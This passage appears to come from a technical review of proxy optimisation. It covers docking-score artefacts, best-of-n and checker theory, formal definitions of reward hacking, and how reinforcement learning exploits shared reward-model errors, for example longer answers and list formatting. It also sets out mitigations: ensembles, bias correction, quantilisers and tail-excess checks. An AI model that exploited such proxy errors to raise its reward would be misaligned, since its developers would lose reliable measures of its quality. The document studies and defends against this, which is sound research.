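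Drug researchers optimise a proxy much harder than researchers have in the language-model experiments. A docking program fits a molecule into a computer model of a protein's binding site and scores the fit. The score is a proxy for how strongly the molecule would bind in the laboratory. Suppliers now list billions of molecules that they have never made but could make on request. Researchers dock a library of these molecules, then order and test perhaps a hundred that scored well.

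Library size then measures optimisation strength, as long as the number of molecules tested stays about the same. Choosing the top 100 of 1.3 billion molecules corresponds to a KL divergence of 16.4 nats. Best-of-n would need about 35 million samples to reach the same divergence, and Gao and colleagues stopped at 60,000.

In *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023) docked between 344 million and about 1.7 billion molecules against each of three receptors: the dopamine receptor D4, the σ2 receptor and the serotonin receptor 5HT2A. They then examined the 5,000 best scores in random subsets of increasing size, starting from 100,000 molecules. The scores improved roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the subset size, with no sign of levelling off.

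The single best score improved faster than the rest because the top-ranked molecules had features that the scoring program handled wrongly, not because they fit the receptor unusually well. These features differed between receptors. For D4, most of the molecules were bent into strained shapes that they would be unlikely to adopt. For σ2, many were in the wrong tautomer, a form of the molecule with a hydrogen atom in the wrong place. When the program scored 1.3 billion molecules, over 98% of the top 100 for σ2 had this fault. Such artefacts were almost absent below about rank 100,000.

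Lyu and colleagues distinguish these artefacts from ordinary scoring errors, which arise because the program only approximates the physics. Ordinary errors affect molecules throughout the ranking, while the artefacts are rare and concentrated at the top. This is close to the contrast between random and structural error, although the ordinary errors would largely recur if the same molecule were docked again.

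They give a simple calculation of how artefacts fill the top ranks as a library grows. Suppose one molecule in 100,000 is an artefact and every artefact outscores every ordinary molecule. A library of a million then contains 10 artefacts, which make up 10% of the top 100. A library of a billion contains 10,000, which fill the top 100. With these numbers, artefacts already fill the top 100 at 10 million molecules.

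The problem would not grow with the size of the library if researchers could test a fixed fraction of it, but this is too expensive. Lyu and colleagues instead suggest spreading the tests over the ranking. In their simulations, they took 20 molecules from each of five ranges, from the top 100 down to ranks between 100,001 and 1,000,000. For large libraries, this reduced the share of artefacts among the tested molecules from 100% to between 25% and 50%. Testing lower-ranked molecules sacrifices little if they are nearly as good as the top ones, which is plausible because the top million molecules out of a billion may have very similar scores.

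All of this evidence comes from scores and simulations. In laboratory tests so far, the hit rate (the share of tested molecules that work) has risen as libraries have grown. It should have fallen if artefacts were spoiling the search in practice.

The largest comparison, *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025), docked 1.7 billion molecules against β-lactamase, an enzyme that lets bacteria resist some antibiotics, and tested 1,521 of them. Compared with an earlier screen of 99 million molecules, 44 of which were tested, the hit rate doubled and the hits were more potent.

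With only 44 molecules tested from the smaller library, part of the improvement could be luck. When the researchers drew smaller samples from their 1,521 results, the hit rate became stable only at several hundred molecules. The same study also found that hit rates and potency improved steadily as the docking score improved among the molecules tested, a result that does not depend on the small screen.

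Results for the cannabinoid receptor CB2 are similar. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* compares a library of 2.6 billion molecules with one of 7 million. The larger library gave more potent molecules and a higher hit rate among high scorers. None of the hits from the smaller library measurably activated or suppressed the receptor, while some from the larger one did at low concentrations. The smaller screen is again weak evidence because it involved only 34 tests. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* also concludes from earlier screens that hit rates and potency seem to improve with library size.

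For D4 and σ2, Lyu and colleagues report that the hit rate rises as the score improves, then levels off at a high value. It would level off like this if better scores stopped adding information at some point. If artefacts had dominated the tested molecules, the hit rate would have dropped at the best scores.

Artefacts can fill the top 100 without lowering the hit rate, probably because researchers don't have to test the raw top of the list. Hundreds of thousands of molecules can score well enough to be worth testing, and once researchers recognise a type of artefact, they can correct the program or remove the affected molecules. A second scoring method with different weaknesses can also catch types of artefact that nobody has recognised yet. *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) rescored top-ranked molecules with slower, more physically detailed methods. For nine targets,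 this lowered the rank of molecules known not to bind and left most true binders where they were.

The docking evidence therefore shows structural error dominating the extreme top of a ranking, as the theory predicts, but it doesn't show worse results in the laboratory. It also follows only one kind of proxy as the library grows. Testing the claim would require comparing two on the same library, for instance a crude scoring program without such structural errors and a precise one with them. The comparisons also don't cover the largest collections now available. Chemists can already order from more than 4 trillion molecules, about 1,500 times as many as the 2.6 billion in the CB2 screen, and a type of artefact too rare to matter in that screen could fill the top of the larger list.

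## Whether one proxy can be called safer at every strength

The biased examiner picks better essays from piles of up to 32, and the noisy examiner picks better ones from larger piles, so which examiner is better depends on the size of the pile. For some pairs of proxies, though, one is better at every size, and comparing the options each would keep is enough to show it.

### A test that covers every n

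Let T(u) be the average goal value of the options a proxy ranks above quantile u, so T(0.9) is the average for its top tenth. If proxy A's average is at least as high as proxy B's at every cut-off u, then A is at least as good under best-of-n for every n.

To see why, consider the runner-up among the n candidates. If the runner-up is at quantile u, the winner is equally likely to be anywhere above u, so its expected goal value is T(u). The runner-up's quantile has density n(n − 1)·uⁿ⁻²·(1 − u), and averaging over it gives

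V(n) = ∫ T(u)·n(n − 1)·uⁿ⁻²·(1 − u) du, taken from 0 to 1

Integration by parts gives the same result. Let G(u) = (1 − u)·T(u), which is the integral of the calibration curve Q from u to 1, so that Q = −G′. Then

∫ Q(u)·n·uⁿ⁻¹ du = −[G(u)·n·uⁿ⁻¹] + ∫ G(u)·n(n − 1)·uⁿ⁻² du

For n ≥ 2, the term in square brackets is zero at u = 0, where uⁿ⁻¹ = 0, and at u = 1, because G(1) = 0. A's result minus B's is therefore a weighted average of T_A(u) − T_B(u), with nonnegative weights.

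The two examiners fail this test in both directions:

| Share of essays kept | Average worth, noisy examiner | Average worth, biased examiner |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.150 | 0.242 |
| 10% | 0.270 | 0.378 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 0.324 |
| 1% | 0.297 | −0.004 |

The biased examiner does better than the noisy one at every cut-off that keeps more than about 3.9% of the essays, and worse at every stricter one. If her defect were 0.2 instead of 0.8, she would do better at every cut-off, and the committee could prefer her without knowing how many essays there were.

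A proxy can fail the test and still be better for every n, because its advantage at other cut-offs may outweigh a slight disadvantage over a narrow range. But the test is exact for a wider class of methods, those that choose by rank and never give a higher-ranked option a lower chance of being chosen than a lower-ranked one. Proxy A is at least as good as B under all these methods if and only if it passes, because each method is a mixture of cut-offs and each cut-off is itself one of the methods.

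When two calibration curves cross once, the test agrees with the limit on reversals. The test can also decide cases that the limit cannot. For example, the limit allows up to two reversals when the curves cross three times, but there are none if A passes the test.

Nobody can measure averages at every cut-off, since the strictest ones keep almost no options. Suppose A passes at every cut-off that keeps at least a share δ of the options. A can then fall behind only when the runner-up is also in the top share δ, which requires at least two of the n candidates to be in that share. If δ is 1 in 10,000, this happens with probability 0.5% for n = 1,000 and 26% for n = 10,000. For essays worth between 0 and 100 marks, A could therefore trail by at most 0.5 marks on average in the first case and 26 in the second. Tests down to the top 1 in 10,000 therefore support a ranking up to about n = 1,000,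 but not far beyond that.

### Different meanings of "safer"

So far, we have called a proxy better if it gives a higher expected goal value. "Safer" may instead mean a lower chance of doing worse than a random pick, a better worst case, or a goal value that peaks at stronger selection, and these criteria can conflict.

Suppose a pile of 1,000 essays contains 90 excellent ones worth 100, 400 decent ones worth 70, 500 weak ones worth 30, and 10 copied ones worth nothing. A random pick is worth 52 on average. One examiner gives top marks to the excellent essays and to the copied ones, which she doesn't recognise as copied. Another distrusts anything unusual and gives top marks to the decent essays. The committee picks at random from the essays with top marks.

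| | Expected worth | Chance of an essay worth less than 52 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner who misses copying | 90 | 10% | 0 |
| Examiner who distrusts the unusual | 70 | 0% | 70 |

A committee should hire the first examiner if it wants the best essay on average, and the second if awarding the prize to a copied essay would cause a scandal.

A later peak alone is a poor guide to which proxy is safer. If the noisy examiner placed only 20% of essays correctly, his results would keep rising however large n became, while the biased examiner's results peak at n = 11. But the biased examiner would still pick better essays for every n from 2 to 98.

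The cut-off test can cover more than the average if it compares the share of kept essays that meet a given standard of quality. If A's share is at least as high as the other proxy's at every cut-off and for every standard, then for every n, A has at least as high an expected goal value, no greater chance of a poor result, and no worse a worst case. Few pairs of real proxies are likely to pass this test.

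### Checkers of right and wrong answers

When an answer is either right or wrong, the expected goal value is the chance of choosing a right one, so raising the average is the same as lowering the chance of failure. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) works out what determines that chance when a checker scores each answer.

Their results use the checker's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Each cut-off on the score accepts a share F of the wrong answers and a share T of the right ones, and the curve plots T against F for every cut-off. A useless checker gives a diagonal line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and a better one gives a curve above that line.

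If a share p of all answers to a question is right, the success rate of best-of-n is

1 − (1 − p)·n·∫ ψ(F)ⁿ⁻¹ dF, taken from 0 to 1

where ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F)) is the chance that a random answer falls below the cut-off. Raising T(F) lowers ψ(F) and so raises the success rate. It follows that if one checker's curve is nowhere below another's, it is at least as good for every n. For right-or-wrong answers, this is the cut-off test in another form.

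If the curves cross, different parts of them matter at different strengths. With two candidates, the gain over a random pick is

p(1 − p)(2 × area under the curve − 1)

The area under the curve is the chance that a right answer outscores a wrong one, with ties counted as half. For very large n, only the start of the curve matters. If it starts at zero with slope s, the success rate approaches sp/(sp + 1 − p), and if it starts above zero, the success rate approaches 1. The strict and lenient checkers whose ranking reversed at n = 10 have areas of 0.80 and 0.965, but the strict one does better for very large n because its curve starts at 0.6 and the lenient one's starts at zero.

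For checkers that only accept or reject, the test needs only two ratios. The acceptance ratio is the checker's acceptance rate for right answers divided by its acceptance rate for wrong ones, and the rejection ratio is the same for rejections. One checker is at least as good as another for every n if its acceptance ratio is at least as high and its rejection ratio is at least as low. Suppose one checker accepts 60% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones, and another accepts 30% and 1.5%. The first accepts more wrong answers, but its acceptance ratio is 30 against 20 and its rejection ratio is 0.41 against 0.71, so it is better for every n from 2 upwards. *T1* (2025), a paper on small language models that use tools to check answers, proves a simple case in which half of all answers are right and both checkers accept the same share of right answers. The checker that rejects more wrong answers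 is then better for every n from 2 upwards.

### Why a small trial cannot settle the order

Dorner and colleagues also proved that results at low compute can be almost useless for predicting results at high compute. If a checker's success rate levels off below 100%, then for any n at which testing stops, another checker could give practically the same results up to that n and then fall to zero, and a third could rise to 100%. The success rate can't fall if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that it never bends upwards, but it can still rise to 100%.

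*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that false positives have little effect on the results of a small trial. It counts a task as failed if the checker accepts none of the n answers. False positives then lower the success rate by at most n times the false positive rate. If a checker accepts one wrong answer in 1,000, the loss with ten attempts per task is at most one percentage point. The ranking of two such checkers in this trial therefore depends almost entirely on how many right answers they accept, although their false positives will limit them as the number of attempts grows.

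In experiments by Dorner and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B answered mathematics problems and larger language models acted as checkers, scoring its answers. On one problem, the checkers gave almost identical results up to three samples and then diverged. Over the whole test set of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B were equally good checkers at low compute, but a clear gap opened at higher compute. The checkers' ranking did not reverse here, and the paper's example of a reversal uses artificial data.

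The theory applies to one question at a time. If one checker's curve is at least as high as another's on every question, that checker is at least as good over the whole set. A single curve pooled over all questions doesn't establish this, because a checker can do well on it by giving higher scores to answers to easy questions. This doesn't help best-of-n, which only compares answers to the same question.

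Changing how strength is measured doesn't remove the reversal. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, limit how far a method may move from the original distribution of answers. If an answer had probability p(y) at the start and has q(y) after selection, the average of q(y)/p(y) over the selected answers must not exceed a limit β. At β = 1 no selection is possible. They studied a method that stays within this limit by sometimes keeping an answer the checker rejects. For small β, their formula for its success rate simplifies to

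p + ρ·√(p(1 − p)(β − 1))

where ρ is the correlation between the checker's verdict and the truth. Once β is large enough, the success rate stops changing. It then falls short of 100% by

(1 − p)(1 − pJ/a)

where a is the share of all answers the checker accepts, and J is 1 minus its two error rates.

When 30% of answers are right, the strict checker has a correlation of 0.72 and the lenient one 0.91. At β = 2, the strict checker reaches a success rate of 63% and the lenient one 72%. Above about β = 5.6, the strict checker reaches 100% while the lenient one stays at 89%, although the lenient one has the higher J. As with choosing by rank, correlation determines which checker does better under weak selection but not under strong selection. In tests with Qwen3 models, the measured curves closely followed the theory.

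### When every policy counts

All these rankings assume that the optimiser selects from a known pool, so they don't cover training. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when a proxy is safe whatever path the optimiser takes.

A proxy and a true reward are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if one policy in the set has a higher expected proxy reward than another but a lower expected true reward. Otherwise they are unhackable, and raising the expected proxy reward within the set never lowers the expected true reward.

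One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because leaving the kitchen uncleaned can at most cancel the gain from cleaning one of the other rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth 2 together.

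This depends on the robot not choosing at random whether to clean a room. If it can, then cleaning only the attic, half the time, earns 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward, while always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is therefore hackable too, although neither reward has changed.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens very generally. Suppose the set contains some policy and every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's. Then a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies in the set exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. If we picture rewards as directions, some small step raises one reward and lowers the other unless the two directions effectively agree.

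The theorem still applies to the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best possible reward, and to the set of all policies that are almost deterministic. But for a finite set of policies, unhackable proxies that differ from the true reward nearly always exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition, missing from the original statement, that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one straight line. If they do, two rewards that both vary along the line must rank the policies either identically or in opposite orders.

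Noise that is redrawn for each mark and averages zero doesn't make a proxy hackable, because it leaves every policy's expected reward unchanged. The careful examiner's bonus for length does change expected rewards, so her marking is generally hackable even if the bonus is tiny. Frozen error changes them too, and in this framework it counts as part of the reward function. But the result concerns expected rewards, and a training run uses a finite number of marks, over which the noise may not average out.

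### Small errors and wrong orders

A hackable proxy can be unsafe even if its errors are small on average, because an average error, like a correlation, can hide rare failures. For example, a reward model that overrates one answer in 10,000 by 10 points and is otherwise exact has an average error of only 0.001. But if a policy gives only that kind of answer, the model would overrate it by 10 points. Low training error therefore doesn't guarantee low regret, which is how much less reward a policy gets than the best policy would.

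A proxy can rank policies wrongly even when its error is limited everywhere. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* studies errors in a system's predictions of the outcomes of its actions, rather than errors in its reward. It proves that any imperfect model can rank two policies wrongly if the set of policies has room for small changes. The exceptions are when the model preserves the whole order, or when either the model's ranking or the true ranking treats all policies as equal.

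It then asks how far ahead a system can plan before a serious mistake becomes possible. Let δ be the largest error in the predicted probabilities for any single action, measured by total variation distance (the most by which the probability of any outcome or group of outcomes can be wrong). Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. A mistake counts as serious if the two policies differ by more than ε in total reward, both in the model and in reality, and the model has them in the wrong order. No such mistake is possible if the planning horizon, in steps, is at most

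½·[(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

With ε = 1, an error of 1% allows a horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.01% allows 101. Reducing the error by a factor of 100 therefore makes the safe horizon only about nine times as long. Still, the guarantee covers every policy as long as the horizon stays within the limit.

### What a limited ranking is worth

Unhackability is a stricter condition than most users of a proxy need. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive". Skalse and colleagues say it is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. The definition counts a policy with a low proxy reward and a high true reward as a problem, even when optimisation would almost never lead there. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. Simple policies of this kind are more worrying, because a system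 might start with one and then lose true reward as its proxy reward rises.

A guarantee about very few policies can still be useful. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) shows that a reward function corrected by its method is unhackable relative to two policies, a trusted reference policy and the policy that is best under the corrected reward. If the corrected reward ranks its best policy above the reference, that policy is at least as good as the reference under the true reward. The guarantee therefore compares the policy that training would ideally reach with one that people already trust, though it doesn't rule out losses during training.

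Best-of-n also produces only a limited set of policies, one for each n. Within that set, the noisy examiner in the worked example is unhackable, because a larger pile always raises both the expected mark and the expected worth of his winner. The biased examiner is unhackable for n up to 11 but hackable beyond that, because her winners' expected marks keep rising while their expected worth falls. The committee can therefore trust her with small piles, despite the theorem about all policies, provided nobody has already searched for essays she overrates.

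## Choosing a proxy and deciding how hard to optimise it

A committee that knows the worth of each essay in a pile can compare two examiners without a theory of their errors. Both examiners mark the whole pile. The committee then works out, for smaller piles drawn from it, how good the essay each examiner marked highest would be.

### Estimating the curve from one pool

Suppose the pool has K options. Rank them by the proxy from lowest score to highest, and let v_j be the goal value of the option in position j. If we draw n options at random from the pool, option j wins when the draw includes it and the other n − 1 options all rank below it. The winner's expected goal value is therefore

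V(n) = Σ v_j·C(j − 1, n − 1)/C(K, n), summed over j from n to K

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Gui and colleagues use this formula, which gives an unbiased estimate for every n up to K.

Suppose five essays are worth 30, 40, 50, 60 and 80. The biased examiner ranks them 30, 50, 60, 80, 40 from lowest mark to highest, and the noisy examiner ranks them 60, 50, 30, 40, 80.

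| n | Biased examiner | Noisy examiner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 52 |
| 2 | 57 | 55 |
| 3 | 54 | 63 |
| 4 | 48 | 72 |
| 5 | 40 | 80 |

The biased examiner does better at n = 2, and the noisy one does better from n = 3 onward. Five essays are far too few to judge either examiner, because a single essay decides the result at n = 5. A developer would average the curves over hundreds of prompts and estimate the margin of error by resampling whole prompts. If both proxies rank the same answers, taking the difference between their results within each prompt removes the variation between easy and hard prompts.

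The developer can then compare the proxies at the n they plan to use, or at each proxy's best n if they are free to choose it. If one proxy has the higher average at every cut-off, the developer doesn't need to know n.

Measuring goal values usually takes the most work, but when n is large, most of the pool can go unmeasured. At n = 100, the top 5% of the ranking receives 99.4% of the weight. If people judged only those answers, leaving out the rest would change the estimate by at most 0.6% of the goal's range.

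The formula works only up to n = K, so a pool of K options can't show what happens at larger n. Collecting more prompts doesn't raise this limit. With 32 answers to each of 512 prompts, a developer has 16,384 answers. If one answer in 10,000 is disastrous and gets the top score, the collection will probably include one or two of them. But such answers win only 0.3% of the time at n = 32, so they will barely affect the curve, even though they would often win at n = 10,000. Collecting the same number of answers as 1,024 for each of 16 prompts would extend the curve to n = 1,024, though 16 prompts may not represent the rest.

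### Tail excess

Gui and colleagues propose a simpler warning sign, the tail excess. This is the average goal value among the top scores minus the overall average. For the options above quantile τ, it is

(1/(1 − τ)) ∫ Q(u) du − (average of Q over the whole pool), with the integral taken from τ to 1

If it is negative, picking at random from the top scorers is worse than picking at random from everything.

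The top group should be about the top 1/n for the intended n, so the top eighth suits n of about 8 and the top 1% suits n of about 100. In the worked example, the biased examiner looks better for the top eighth, with a tail excess of 0.38 against the noisy examiner's 0.26. For the top 1%, the noisy examiner looks better, with 0.30 against −0.004.

The public pools of 32 answers in which Gui and colleagues found few failures come from PPE, a collection of about 500 prompts in each of five tasks, with answers written by four language models. Gui and colleagues ranked the answers with 13 reward models, which made 65 pairs of task and reward model, and computed the tail excess for the top four answers in each pool. The tail excess was negative for six pairs, all on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems.

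| Reward model | Pairs of answers ranked correctly | Tail excess (points) | Best n | Accuracy lost from best n to n = 32 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 39% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

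A best n of 1 means that optimising against the reward model did harm at any strength. Nemotron is by far the largest of the six, so size did not prevent this. The wrong programs at the top of these rankings were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to be valid Python with a documented function of the right name, so a check for obvious faults would not have removed them.

Gui and colleagues also tested whether tail excess predicts where limiting n will help. They split the prompts in half and, if the tail excess was negative in one half, chose the n that worked best there and measured its effect in the other. They then swapped the halves and repeated the test. Measuring the effect in the same half would overstate it, because the n that looks best in a set of data does so partly by luck.

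This gave 130 tests, and the limit clearly raised accuracy in nine. Tail excess distinguished these nine from the rest with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.983, which means that a random test from the nine had a lower tail excess than a random test from the other 121 98.3% of the time. Plain ranking accuracy had an AUC of 0.972. The difference is too small to distinguish from zero, especially with only nine positive cases.

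Ranking accuracy did so well because the six failing reward models rank programs badly throughout, and four of them put the wrong program first more often than not. Tail excess should be most useful for a proxy that ranks well overall and fails only at the top, but the PPE pools contained no clear example of one. A developer can easily check both measures because they use the same data.

Compared with always using n = 32, the limits raised accuracy by 9.2 points for the six failing pairs and by 0.85 points on average over all 65. A softer rule, which sampled from all 32 answers with probability proportional to exp(λu), did about equally well. Here u is the answer's quantile, and λ was tuned on the first half of the prompts.

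### Adding measurements and judges

Averaging repeated measurements reduces only the error that is redrawn each time. Even then, it can occasionally make a choice worse. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) gives an example with two options worth 0 and 0.5, where each score is too high or too low by exactly 1 with equal probability. Choosing by one score gives an expected worth of 0.375, and choosing by the average of two gives 0.344. With single scores, the better option loses only when its error is −1 and the other's is +1, which happens 25% of the time. With averages of two, it also loses when the other's error is higher by only 1, so it loses 31% of the time. With normal errors of equal spread, averaging always helps.

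An ensemble is a group of different judges whose scores are combined. It can reduce frozen and systematic errors as well as redrawn ones, but only those that its members don't share. If k judges' errors have the same variance and an average correlation of r, their average is as accurate as that of

k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

judges with independent errors. This effective number never exceeds 1/r, so with r = 0.5 an ensemble of any size is worth at most two independent judges. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, found that four reward models were worth only about 1.5.

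Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues provided early evidence on shared errors in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, which also changed the text each one saw. They then turned each model into five reward models with different seeds. All 25 had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

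The team then built ensembles of five reward models and tested them on a summarisation task. When a single reward model selected the summary, a larger reward model scored it above the original model's summary 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared one pretraining run, and to 90% with an ensemble whose members came from five runs.

Reinforcement learning still exploited errors that all five reward models in the ensemble shared. When a model was trained to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about half, compared with only 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models extrapolate in the same way when answers are far from their training data, so their scores agree even when they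 are wrong.

Coste and colleagues had reported more optimistic results that year. In their experiments, cautious ensembles prevented any fall in quality under best-of-n, as judged by a gold reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences instead. They also found that taking the lowest score in the ensemble, one of the two cautious rules, was generally worse than the alternatives they tried.

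Newer studies suggest that a diverse panel of judges is hard to assemble. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two judges trained identically except for the seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second judge to a panel raised the panel's effective size by only 0.11. On the RewardBench test, removing one group of judges with correlated errors corrected 150 of the 319 verdicts that the majority had got wrong. That count doesn't subtract any correct verdicts that the same removal would have made wrong.

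Using models from different developers doesn't guarantee that their errors will differ, either. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) compared judges from the Qwen and Gemma families. The larger Qwen judge's errors were more like a Gemma judge's than like the smaller Qwen judge's. The study also tested six combinations of models as replacements for a judge. Accuracy improved by 10.0 points with the combination whose errors were least like the original judge's, and by 3.0 points with the one whose errors were most like them. Six cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that it is worth measuring how much judges' errors overlap before adding another judge.

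Measuring the overlap requires some outside knowledge of the goal. Suppose three examiners all give five extra marks to long essays. Their marks would be the same if long essays were five marks better and the examiners had no bias. Afrin and Shihab prove in general that no calculation from the judges' scores alone can reveal an error that all of them share. Disagreement between judges measures only the errors they don't share, which averaging already reduces.

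Noise in an outside measure creates a different problem, because it looks like error the judges share. If the measure is too low for some answer, every judge seems to overrate that answer. Two outside measures with independent errors solve this. We compute each judge's apparent errors against both measures and use the covariance between the two sets, which cancels the measures' own noise. Good pairs are hard to find, though. When Afrin and Shihab used two reward models as outside measures, the models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

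Ensembles can still be useful. On 120 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, averaging the scores of five reward models raised the share of right answers chosen by 2.8 percentage points compared with using a single reward model. More sophisticated ways of combining the scores did not clearly beat the plain average. The model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so the result may not hold for stronger models.

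Disagreement between judges can also mislead developers who use it to filter training data. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a method that drops the answers on which judges disagree most, and warns that this could discard cases where only one judge noticed a safety problem.

### Correcting a known bias

If the committee knows that an examiner rewards length, it can estimate the bonus and subtract it. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) does this for reward models without retraining them. Many reward models turn an answer into a long list of numbers h and compute the score as a weighted sum of them, w·h plus a constant. The method changes only the weights w.

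For each attribute on a prepared list, such as length, confidence or flattery, it learns to detect the attribute from h. It then finds the direction C in which h tends to move as the attribute increases, and removes part of the weights along that direction:

new w = w − λ·(w·C)/(C·C)·C

At λ = 1, moving h along C no longer changes the score. The method uses the λ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference data by more than a set amount. For a new dataset, it uses only the answers and scores to select which attributes to correct.

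Liu and colleagues tested five reward models on pairs of answers designed to expose such biases. The correction raised average accuracy from 52.5% to 60.8% on one benchmark, from 67.0% to 73.9% on another and from 32.8% to 50.8% on a third. The third contains pairs in which style and human preference conflict, and the corrected models' accuracy on it was about chance level.

The correction also helped in training. Qwen3-4B's answers averaged 274 words before training, 331 after training with an uncorrected reward model and 285 with the corrected one. Claude Sonnet 5 rated their quality at 4.24, 4.29 and 4.53 out of 10, respectively. For Llama-3.2-3B, the correction also led to shorter answers, but quality was about the same with either reward model.

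A partial correction can be enough, because a shallower defect moves the crossing point to a larger n or removes it. But the method can correct only for attributes that somebody has listed. If the examiner also favours a topic that nobody has thought of, that bias remains and will show up under strong enough selection.

### Limiting how far selection can go

A quantiliser picks at random from the top-scoring fraction f of the options instead of always picking the top scorer. This makes any option at most 1/f times as likely to be picked as it would be in a random draw from all the options. If one in 10,000 essays in the pile is disastrous, a random pick from the top tenth is disastrous at most one time in 1,000, regardless of the pile's size or where the proxy's errors lie.

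Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, since it makes no option more than n times as likely. Best-of-8 therefore has the same worst-case limit as a quantiliser that picks at random from the top eighth, but the quantiliser gives a higher expected worth. With the noisy examiner, the expected worth is 0.23 for best-of-8 and 0.26 for the quantiliser, and the improvement is similar with the biased examiner. The quantiliser needs a larger pile, because with only eight essays the top eighth is just the winner.

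A KL penalty does not guarantee this because it limits only an average, so a policy can still make a few very rare answers far more common.

If pupils have already searched for essays the examiner overrates, a quantiliser can't undo that search, and neither can a cap on n. When the proxy is good, with random, light-tailed error of equal spread, the top scorer is the best bet, so a quantiliser that chooses at random from the top eighth gives up value for no benefit.

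Pessimistic selection discounts high scores that may be errors, for instance by subtracting an allowance for uncertainty. Gui and colleagues describe two recent versions. Audrey Huang and colleagues (2025) propose a rule designed so that adding candidates doesn't make the result worse, but it requires the probability that the language model assigns to each answer. Best-of-Tails (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates how heavy the tail of the reward scores is and uses that estimate to adjust between ordinary and pessimistic selection.

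Best-of-Tails is practical because it needs no known goal values, but the distribution of scores can't show whether the highest scorers are good. In the PPE tests, a simple measure of the spread of the top scores had an area under the curve of only 0.355, which is worse than guessing. Best-of-Tails uses a different measure, however. Gui and colleagues could not compare either pessimistic method with a cap because the public data lacked what those methods need.

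### Using a biased and a noisy proxy together

The committee can use both examiners. The biased one can reduce a large pile to a shortlist, and the noisy one can then mark the shortlist.

Suppose that, as in the earlier table for normal noise, worth has a standard deviation of 1 and each of the noisy examiner's marks has an error variance of 3. The pile has 1,000 essays. The biased examiner's top 20 contains ten enormous essays worth −1 each, which she ranks first, and ten excellent ones worth 2.6 each. On her own, she would choose an essay worth −1. If the noisy examiner marked the whole pile once, his winner would be worth 1.62 on average. If he marks only her top 20, he picks an enormous essay less than 1% of the time, and his winner is worth about 2.6 on average, even though he gives only 20 marks instead of 1,000.

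This works because each examiner makes up for the other's weakness. Her shortlist excludes the hundreds of mediocre essays that could have beaten the best ones by luck, and he doesn't favour long essays. It would fail if he shared her bias or if the shortlist contained nothing good. If there were 100,000 essays, with the same share of enormous ones, her top 20 would all be enormous.

The noisy examiner's marks would reveal that problem, because they would average close to −1 for the shortlist. More generally, unbiased marks can replace the known goal values v_j in the formula for V(n). The formula only adds up goal values with fixed weights, so errors that average zero leave the estimate unbiased. Marks too noisy to pick a winner from a large pile can therefore still show where the biased examiner's results start to fall.

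In the other worked example, worth runs from −0.5 to 0.5. Suppose an unbiased marker's error has a standard deviation of 0.5. If he marks the biased examiner's winners from 100 piles of 11 and 100 piles of 100, the average mark for each pile size has a standard error of at most 0.07. The winners' true average worth is 0.345 for piles of 11 and 0.096 for piles of 100, so he will usually detect the difference. Finding the exact pile size at which average worth peaks would take far more marks, but a rough idea of where to stop is enough here.

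The marks used for this check must not have influenced the ranking. Otherwise a high mark would both put an essay at the top and count as evidence that it deserved to be there, which is the winner's curse again. The simplest solution is to mark the winner once more after the ranking. If the noisy examiner has marked 20 essays four times each, this brings the total from 80 marks to 81, and the extra mark is an unbiased estimate of the winner's worth.

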